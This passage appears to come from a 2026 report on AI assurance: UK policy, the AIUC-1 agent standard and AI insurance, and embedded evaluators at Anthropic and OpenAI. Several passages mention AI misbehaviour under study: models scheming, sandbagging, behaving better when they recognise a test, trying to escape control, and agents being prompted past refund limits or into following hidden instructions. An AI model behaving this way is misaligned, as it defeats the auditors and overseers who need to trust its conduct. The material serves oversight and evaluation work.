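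In its first year the consortium is supposed to write the code of ethics, produce the skills framework and map the information that assessors need from their clients. A certification scheme for individuals may follow, probably starting with AI auditors because auditing is relatively mature.

Some members have a stake in the outcome. BCS, which certifies people, had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals and could benefit from running one. techUK represents companies that build and buy AI as well as those that assess it, so companies under audit will help decide what auditors should be able to see. These companies have useful knowledge of the security risks of sharing a model. But if the map of information requirements lists only what developers are already happy to share, it won't solve the problem that led the government to ask for it.

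The £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund is meant to pay for new ways of finding and reducing the risks of highly capable AI. Applications for the first round were due to open in spring 2026, but it is unclear whether they did. Clark told Parliament that the fund would focus on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy. The fund equals about 1% of the market's estimated GVA for one year. That is enough to support some useful research, but it is unlikely to turn a £6.53 billion market into an £18.8 billion one.

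### After the change of government

Andy Burnham became prime minister about six weeks after the consortium's launch and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had sponsored the roadmap. However, Stanciuc (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*, reported that the AI minister would now attend cabinet, which gave AI more senior representation in government. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, described responsibility for technology policy as scattered across government and found experts divided about the changes.

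The AI Security Institute still has the government's support. In October, Narayan promised it a significant role in shaping technical standards (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). Later that month, HM Treasury announced another £120 million for the institute to test new systems and develop such standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). That is about 11 times the assurance fund.

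The future of the roadmap's own projects is less certain. By November 2026 the government's website labelled the roadmap as a publication of the previous administration. Such labels are routine and don't show whether the new government has kept or cancelled a policy. The consortium's first year runs until June 2027, so the lack of a finished code or skills framework is not yet evidence of failure.

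In his speech, Narayan recalled the factory inspectorate of 1833, which Parliament created because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. It began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison is an argument for public inspectors with their own expertise, whereas the roadmap relies mainly on a private market. The two approaches could work together, since private assessors also need the technical standards that the institute is helping to develop. But according to the roadmap, the institute concentrates on security risks from advanced AI, not AI in general. Its extra £120 million will probably do little to help a hospital find out whether its hiring software is fair.

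## AIUC-1: a standard, an audit and insurance sold together

Britain's roadmap gives companies little new reason to buy assurance. Insurers could give them one by refusing to cover untested AI systems. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, built its business on this idea. It publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, tests agents against it, and sells insurance to companies whose agents pass.

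AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Fortune (2025)). Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, previously worked at Anthropic. In September 2026, *AIUC $40m* reported that the company had raised $40 million (Neely (2026)).

### What an agent has to pass

LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the January 2026 version, some of them optional. They cover six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society. Aguardic, a software vendor, counts seven requirements on data and privacy, all mandatory, and 12 on safety, the largest area.

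AIUC updates the standard every quarter. It developed the standard with MITRE (a non-profit research organisation), the Cloud Security Alliance and a Stanford laboratory, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against it. More than 250 security chiefs from large companies belong to a consortium that helps shape the standard. Many of their employers buy AI, so they have a good reason to want a demanding standard. But KPMG announced that it would join the consortium when it got its own agent certified, so some members also have to pass the standard they help write.

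In its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC uses unauthorised refunds as an example of how the controls work. Suppose the hospital buys an agent that answers questions about bills and can refund patients. Under control D003, the vendor shows that the agent can use only approved tools, that refunds have a limit, and that the system records every attempt. It can also require a person to approve sensitive actions. Under D004, a tester tries to make the agent break these rules, perhaps by asking for a $5,000 refund when the limit is $200, or for another patient's bill. The report records what counted as a pass, what the tester found and whether the vendor fixed it.

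This is a clear improvement on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which a company can get without any outsider attacking its AI. But documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's requirements on safety and society, as Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

He also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. If the vendor's agent passed with a refund limit of $200 and the hospital raises the limit to $10,000, the test results no longer describe the hospital's agent. AIUC accepts the general point, having told the Financial Stability Board that testing the underlying model can't establish whether a particular deployment has adequate controls.

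### Who does which part

Certification takes roughly four to ten weeks, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, a certified vendor. An accredited auditor examines the agent's code, settings and logs, and writes a report. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Schellman was the first accredited auditor. BSI now audits companies' operational controls for AIUC-1, and Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on 4 November.

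| Task | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the criteria | AIUC, with outside contributors | ISO and IEC | AICPA |
| Checks the assessors | AIUC | National accreditation bodies | State boards and AICPA peer reviewers |
| Examines the records | An auditor the vendor chooses | A certifier the company chooses | An accounting firm the company chooses |
| Attacks the AI | AIUC | No one, as a rule | No one, as a rule |
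| Issues the result | AIUC | The certifier | The accounting firm |
| Sells insurance based on the result | AIUC | No one | No one |

The certified companies include ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, and the coding companies Cursor and Lovable. Several sell to accountants and finance departments. Fieldguide (2026), whose software helps auditors, announced its certificate in May, and BlackLine followed on 18 November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

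CFO Dive reports that testers found no critical or major vulnerabilities in KPMG's agent in more than 900 technical tests, including attempts to make it hallucinate or follow hidden instructions. That is a good result, but an agent that fails one such test in a thousand has about a 41% chance of passing 900 in a row.

### The offering with the accountants

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. They described it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). The offering is still a pilot, and the *Journal of Accountancy* expects the full launch in early 2027.

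A licensed accounting firm has to do the SOC 2 examination, while AIUC would presumably continue to run the technical tests and issue the certificate. The hospital would learn from the accountants whether the vendor controls its staff's access to patient records, and from AIUC whether a stranger can prompt the agent to reveal them. Buyers need both answers, but until now they have often had to rely on a clean SOC 2 report for the second.

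Desai calls the offering a promising step and mentions the quarterly retests in particular. Her firm, Schellman, earns money from AIUC-1 audits, but the retests are useful. If a vendor changes its model the day after a test, customers may use an untested version for a year when tests are annual, but for only three months when they are quarterly. A vendor that changes its model every month would still sell two of every three versions untested.

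AIUC's own advice to the Financial Stability Board is stricter. AIUC recommends targeted reassessment after any material change, including a new model version, new instructions, new tools or wider permissions. A certificate that required retests after each of these changes would be worth more than one that required them only on a schedule, but it would also cost more and give vendors a reason to call their changes minor.

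The partnership also affects accountability. An accountant who does careless SOC 2 work can face peer review or lose a licence, although SOC 2 auditing has many weaknesses too. Nobody has comparable power over AIUC if its technical tests are careless.

### Why an insurer might demand good controls

An insurer has to pay when a product it covers fails, whereas an ordinary certifier gets its fee either way. The insurer therefore has a reason to find out which controls prevent losses and to insist on them. According to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025), AIUC ties the price and availability of cover to audit results.

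Suppose the refund agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, so the insurer pays an average of $100,000 a year. If a person approves every large refund, the chance falls to 1% and the average to $50,000. The insurer can offer the vendor a $30,000 discount for adding the approval step and still save $20,000. If the step costs less than $30,000, the vendor has a financial reason to make the agent safer even if no law requires it.

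Insurers have helped set safety standards before. CSIS, an American think tank, points out in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that fire insurers founded the body that still drafts many American fire codes. It also argues that insurers can change their conditions faster than legislators can change a statute, which matters because AI is changing so quickly. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told a Senate subcommittee in 2025 that insurance "imposes performance standards, and validates operational discipline".

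### Who loses money when a certified agent fails

The argument is strongest when the body that sets the conditions also pays the claims, but AIUC apparently pays few of them. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that AIUC's policies cover up to $50 million and that AIUC says "the world's most trusted insurers" back them, without naming the insurers. A single claim at that limit would exceed the $40 million in Neely's report, so other companies must carry most of the risk.

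If AIUC's certified agents caused a run of large claims, insurers would still stop working with it, and its contracts with them may also make it share the losses. But these penalties are slower and weaker than having to pay the claims itself. According to Zeltser, the founders argue that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly, but "directly" is probably too strong.

The penalty is weaker still when a company gets a certificate without buying insurance, because no insurer loses money if the certified agent's controls fail. ElevenLabs became the first company with a policy based on AIUC-1 in February 2026. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, says the policy covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks. It is unclear how many of the other certified companies have bought a policy.

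AIUC gains whenever AIUC-1 spreads. It writes the standard, approves the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites another critic, Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. More of AIUC's customers would fail a stricter standard. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, a practice that helped inflate ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits because TBPN Digest describes AIUC-1 as modelled partly on the ratings of Moody's, one of those agencies.

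A vendor that needs a certificate to close a sale will often prefer the easiest one to get, and under AIUC-1 it chooses both the scope and the auditor. If the vendor buys only a small policy, the insurer has little money at stake and so little reason to examine the agent closely.

Cyber insurance, which grew into a business worth billions of dollars a year, is the most discouraging precedent. CSIS describes a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to improve their customers' security. The insurers set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. By routinely reimbursing ransoms, they may also have helped to finance the criminals.

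CSIS replies that cyber insurers could not inspect their customers' systems and had no shared data on incidents and no common standard to audit against. This diagnosis is plausible, though the paper's sponsor, a non-profit called Fathom, has an interest in it because it promotes licensed verifiers for AI. AIUC has a standard and its own test results, which puts it ahead of the early cyber insurers. It will face a harder test when a competitor offers the same cover for less and asks only for a questionnaire.

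### Too little data to set a price

Insurers set prices from past claims, and for AI agents they have very few. Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses* (2026) describes claims at Resilience, a cyber insurer, from January 2024 to June 2026. Resilience regarded attacks by AI agents as a warning sign but had not yet seen them in its claims.

A clean loss record is weaker evidence of low risk than it looks. Suppose an insurer covers 100 agents for three years each and has no losses. As with 300 test cases, those 300 policy-years let the insurer rule out only loss rates above about 1% a year at 95% confidence, because at a 1% rate there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no losses (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05).

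The difference greatly affects the premium. If each loss costs $10 million, a rate of 1% means an average cost of $100,000 per policy each year, while 0.1% means $10,000. After three loss-free years, the insurer still can't reliably tell the two rates apart. To rule out rates above 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 loss-free policy-years, or 30 years with the same 100 agents.

The agents would change within three years, let alone 30. Over three years, AIUC would update its standard about 12 times and most vendors would change their models, so the earliest policy-years would describe products that no longer exist. Many of the agents would also share a model, so their records would not be independent, and 300 policy-years would contain less information than the calculation assumes.

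The size of a loss is as uncertain as its frequency, because cases vary too much to give an insurer a useful average. CSIS compares the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada lost over its chatbot's false answer with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement.

Technical tests can supply some of the missing data quickly. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports more than 5,000 simulated attacks, far more than the number of real claims an insurer could expect. But tests don't show how often people will attack the agent or what each successful attack will cost. If one attack in 5,000 succeeds, an agent that faces ten attacks a year will almost never fail, while one that faces 10,000 will fail about twice a year. Only experience can supply these figures, so AIUC can use its tests to rank agents by risk long before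 it can price their insurance accurately.

### Losses that insurers can't pool

Insurance works by pooling risks that are mostly unrelated. Suppose an insurer covers 100 agents for $10 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a full loss in any year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than five full losses in one year is about one in 2,000. If all 100 agents run on the same model and a fault in it makes them fail together, the expected cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion.

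Kalinich has said insurers can't afford one AI provider's mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. This fear limits how much cover they offer. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Specialist policies for other companies cover at most $25 million to $50 million.

The argument for insurers as standard-setters is therefore weakest for the worst outcomes. If a vendor's agent could cause $2 billion of damage but its policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer has no financial reason to demand a control that only makes the larger disaster less likely. In July 2026, 37 authors from AIUC, Anthropic, OpenAI, large insurers and other organisations published *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which argues that cover in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. CSIS says the report outlines three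 layers of cover, like those for American nuclear power. Private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry-funded pool would pay the next tens of billions, and the government would back both.

### What other insurers cover and what they exclude

AIUC is one of several specialists. The oldest is Munich Re, a German reinsurer that has sold a policy called aiSure since 2018. Munich Re and the customer agree on how accurate a particular AI system should be, and the policy pays out if the system does worse. This gives Munich Re a strong reason to test the system first.

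Armilla sells policies of up to $25 million that cover AI errors, hallucinations and underperformance. Members of the Lloyd's insurance market in London back the policies, and Lloyd's says Armilla evaluates the models itself. Testudo, which launched its product in January 2026, insures companies against lawsuits over their use of generative AI. AXA XL, a larger insurer, added some AI cover to its cyber policies in 2024, but only for companies that develop or run their own generative models.

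General insurers have mostly moved away from covering AI losses. By 2026 more than 60 insurance groups, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed to exclude these losses from standard business policies in the United States. CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April. LaPorte (2026), in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, says insurers have won approvals in all 50 states.

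The exclusions differ in breadth. Most of the filings use templates for generative AI from the Insurance Services Office, an American company that writes standard policy wording and is unrelated to the standards body ISO. The templates took effect in January 2026, and the company confirmed in July that it was drafting others for AI agents. W.R. Berkley proposed much broader wording that excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a patient sued the hospital over a fall and alleged that AI had drawn up the nurses' rota, the insurer could refuse to pay even if the allegation was false.

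An insurer with an approved exclusion may not have used it. AIG, for example, said it had no plans to. Most policies still don't mention AI, so they neither explicitly include nor exclude the risk. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports AIUC's finding that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may lie in such "silent" cover. AIUC benefits from worry about silent cover because it sells an alternative, but insurers, brokers and academics also worked on its report.

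CSIS also cites a table by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, which compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations, or 80%, as excluded. The 80% figure exaggerates the gap, because nobody expects every policy to cover every risk. If each risk had exactly one policy that fully covered it, the table would still show 98 combinations, or 88%, as excluded. Claims that a hiring tool discriminated, for instance, remain insurable under employment policies, so the hospital may already have cover for its ranking software.

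Two American scholars of insurance law, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that worries about whether AI is insurable will prove exaggerated. They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and expect a separate market to develop as it did for cyber risks. Companies seem to want such a market. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90% said they needed cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for cover for generative AI.

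If general insurers start using their exclusions, more of these companies will need a specialist policy, and AIUC-1 will be one way to get it. That would give vendors a commercial reason to have their agents tested, but not necessarily a reason to want a hard test, unless specialist insurers charge noticeably more for agents that do badly.

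## Outside assessors at the leading AI companies

AIUC can test a refund agent by attacking it, but the agent probably runs on a model from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The attack doesn't show how that company trained the model or what its staff know about the model's faults. A fault in the model can affect every product built on it, which is also why insurers worry about many agents failing together. The few outsiders who examine the developers come mostly from research groups and work very differently from the rest of the assurance market.

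### Who they are and what they test

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures what models can do by themselves and assesses the risk that a developer could lose control of them. Apollo Research looks for "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developer. Transluce, another non-profit, studies how models behave, including whether they deceive or manipulate people. Goodfire, a company, analyses what happens inside a model as it works. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

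A certifier can sell the same ISO/IEC 42001 audit to hundreds of companies, and each gets a certificate to show to buyers. METR and its peers have only a handful of developers to examine. They design many of their tests themselves and issue no certificate, and some refuse payment. They mainly produce public reports, which can be critical of the developer and which an organization such as a hospital can't order.

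Outside assessors also need the developers' cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since 2023, and METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of Chinese models that anyone can download.

Assessors used to do most of this work on nearly finished models, shortly before release. For GPT-5, OpenAI had outside teams test how well the model worked alone on long tasks, whether it schemed or deceived, and how much it could help with laboratory work and hacking. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing comes too late, because a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use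 of the model. In addition, a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

Some developers had already begun to share more with METR. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. In March 2026, it reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw "chain of thought", the text a model writes while it reasons.

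### A definition of frontier AI auditing

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and 46 others, proposed a much more thorough kind of examination. A third party with deep, secure access to non-public information would rigorously verify what a developer claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. A system counts as "frontier" if it is general-purpose and no more than a year behind the best.

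Some of the authors have an interest in the proposal. Six work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could do such audits, and two work for AIUC. The paper states that authorship doesn't imply endorsement by anyone's employer. The authors know the practical problems better than almost anyone, but their interest also makes them likely to think more auditors are needed.

The audits would cover four categories of risk:

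- Intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, weapons development or fraud.
- Unintended behaviour, such as an agent that permanently deletes critical files.
- Information security, including theft of the model itself.
- "Emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm.

Brundage and colleagues compared the categories with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. They say the categories cover every incident except those that didn't involve frontier AI or didn't cause very significant harm. That is mildly reassuring, although they themselves judged which harms were significant. They deliberately left out slower changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

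Auditors would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the rest of it. An auditor might correctly find that the model behind a hospital's chatbot refuses dangerous requests. But the developer would still be dangerous if its engineers used a stronger model without filters and a thief could copy either model from a badly protected server.

### Four levels of assurance

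Audits differ in how much the auditor checks rather than takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor still assumes | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal information; key staff | That the company's statements are mostly true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
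| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, records of computing, and internal messages about safety | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
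| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus the chips and buildings, with surprise inspections | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help an amateur break into a hospital's network, and that managers check this before every release. At AAL-1, an auditor spends three weeks asking several versions of the model to do parts of such an attack, first with the filters on and then off. The auditor also reads a summary of the company's own tests and asks a few senior people who approves a release. If nothing alarming turns up, the auditor can report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model reliably helps with such attacks. The auditor has to take the company's word that customers get the same model and that managers follow the release procedure.

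At AAL-2, the auditor spends months on the same claim and checks much of what the first auditor accepted. A statistical signature can confirm that the audited model is the one customers use. The auditor looks inside the model for signs of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The auditor also reads the release checklists and asks engineers as well as managers what happened the last time a test went badly.

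The auditor also repeats some of the company's tests. Suppose the company tested the model's hacking in ten ways and reported only the three most reassuring results. The AAL-1 auditor sees only those three in the summary. If the AAL-2 auditor picks three of the ten tests at random from the logs, the chance of picking the same three is one in 120, so the auditor will almost certainly notice the selection. But if someone deleted the other seven from the logs, the AAL-2 auditor would probably miss the selection too, because an audit at this level can catch sloppiness and cherry-picking but not careful fraud.

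Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the highest level of assurance practiced at the time and count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples. Three of them work for METR, but the group concedes that work at this level wouldn't qualify as an audit under some other professions' standards. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

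### Why the two highest levels aren't feasible yet

An AAL-3 auditor must be able to confirm that a company isn't secretly training another model, which means accounting for the company's computing power. Suppose the company has 200,000 chips and its records account for what 98% of them did last month. The other 4,000 may have been idle or broken, or they may have trained a model the auditor doesn't know about. To find out, the auditor needs records that the company can't alter, and the tools for producing them at this scale are still being researched. Developers and assessors have tried one such tool, secure enclaves, only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

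The institutions needed for AAL-3 are also missing. At that level, several accredited auditors would work under an oversight body that could read their unredacted reports and inspect the audit itself, and someone other than the company would pay. Proposals to license auditors are still at an early stage.

AAL-4 is closer to arms control. Auditors would assume that a rich and determined company, or a government, was trying to cheat them. They would destroy sample chips to look for tampering, send in separate teams that share no tools or staff, and pay rewards to whistleblowers. The paper suggests such audits might one day verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

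They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. These dates now look optimistic, because most arrangements that developers and assessors made in autumn 2026 were short pilots.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made the same promise.

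Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace and can use its internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

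OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Each assesses a defined subject, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | Notable term |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to escape control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
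| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar faults | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually detailed. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests, many transcripts and some safety documentation. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It describes this access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

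Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. If it found that an unreleased model deceived its users far more often than the public one, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gets the full report, but it could not tell the public. Yet Apollo Research's first argument for embedding evaluators was that some of the worst risks may arise from internal use. Developers have understandable reasons to keep unreleased products secret, but they could still let assessors publish such findings after a fixed delay or without technical details.

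Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI's employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a safety monitor was off for a week. Apollo can report the gap if it appears in the logs. If it doesn't, and OpenAI declines to confirm the remark, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from unverified claims, but it makes interviews much less useful for finding things that nobody wrote down.

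Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "meta-transparency", the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of the work. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI is not allowed to ask Apollo to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable.

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible assessors but hasn't kept Altman's promise of employee-level access. Transluce's description of its access supports him. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, so OpenAI may still keep part of the promise.

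These arrangements mix features of more than one of the four levels. Transluce's six weeks would be short even for some AAL-1 audits, but it will see documents that fall under AAL-2. Apollo's four months are closer to the length of an AAL-2 audit. No assessor is examining either company as a whole.

### What METR could publish

METR has published the most since these agreements began. It has investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, and has reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. The pilots at Transluce and Apollo Research are too recent to have produced final reports.

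On 5 November, METR published its first report from inside Anthropic, about how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models improve faster has less time to test each one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, or about 28 person-weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI.

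METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising. The main measurement, a combined benchmark score, gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses gave from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

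Readers need the evidence to judge whether "about twice" is a good summary of such a wide range, but they can't see most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In its spring report on four developers, METR said that, apart from the exceptions it stated, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

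The redactions were sizable, though their purpose may have been narrow. Anthropic's reason for them is plausible, because details of how to speed up AI research are among a developer's most valuable secrets. But the public can check only part of METR's reasoning, and for the rest it has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement if METR is more independent.

Access to Anthropic's private report allowed METR to find something it could not have learned from the public version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. In the confidential version, Anthropic put its central estimate at just under two and added that the real figure could plausibly be higher than that. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private figures, and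 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was true, but it gave a more reassuring impression than its own staff had.

### How independent the assessors are

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close ties to the company, and only as much authority as Anthropic allows. METR differs most from bank supervisors in its authority. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, but Anthropic invited METR and can presumably end the arrangement. If METR found a fault that would delay a profitable release, Anthropic couldn't veto the report, but METR would know that its future access depended on Anthropic's goodwill.

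If a developer refuses access or removes important evidence, the assessors' main recourse is to say so publicly. This works as long as the developer cares about the embarrassment, which it may not if its competitors admit no assessors at all. METR has also made modest claims for some of its reports. Sato, a METR staff member, defended OpenAI's right to review METR's GPT-5 report before publication partly on the grounds that the report was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". He added that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

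METR's record is some evidence that it will criticise a developer it depends on. In May, METR (2026) found that part of an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. By comparison, researchers found no published audit in which one of New York's hiring auditors failed anyone. However, criticism of a report does a developer little harm. Nobody outside the companies knows of a case in which an assessor's finding stopped a major release against the developer's wishes, so these relationships may not yet have been tested by a dispute that serious.

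Personal ties are harder to remove. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for accountants. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and many people with the necessary skills have worked for a developer or own shares in one.

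Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and would make people wait before moving between auditing and industry. Because experts are scarce, they would let a developer's recent employees help with narrow technical tasks, but not lead the audit. OpenAI's terms include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. OpenAI also has to approve each Transluce employee who works on site, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a developer could misuse such a power to keep out a persistent critic.

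Financial conflicts of interest are less of a problem for now. Donations fund METR, which discloses any conflicts it can't remove. It accepts no payment for these assessments, although developers give it free use of their models, some of which it also uses for its own research and engineering. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and will provide devices and a temporary workspace.

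Goodfire has closer ties to OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks its work for OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. The work may still make the models safer, but an assessor whose main readers are the developer's own researchers provides less assurance to anyone else.

Donations could pay for more than they do now. Two AAL-2 audits a year for each of five developers would cost about $10 million at the lowest estimate. But finding enough experts might be harder than finding the money, and larger programmes would probably need regular fees. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's income. A firm that audited only five frontier developers would get an average of 20% of its income from each. It could take on other clients,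 as accounting firms do, but then it would look more like the commercial firms whose incentives have caused many problems.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit, and have called for progress by the end of 2026. Refusing payment is the simplest solution, but it leaves the assessors dependent on developers for access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the whole effort may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings.

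## Rules on who may audit AI companies

METR and the other groups that examine leading AI companies do so by invitation. In 2026 American politicians began to make outside assessment an obligation, before anyone had settled who is qualified to do it. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an auditor by the end of 2026. Illinois will require yearly audits from January 2028, but California's register of AI auditors does not have to open until January 2029.

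### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), every company that trains or deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits.

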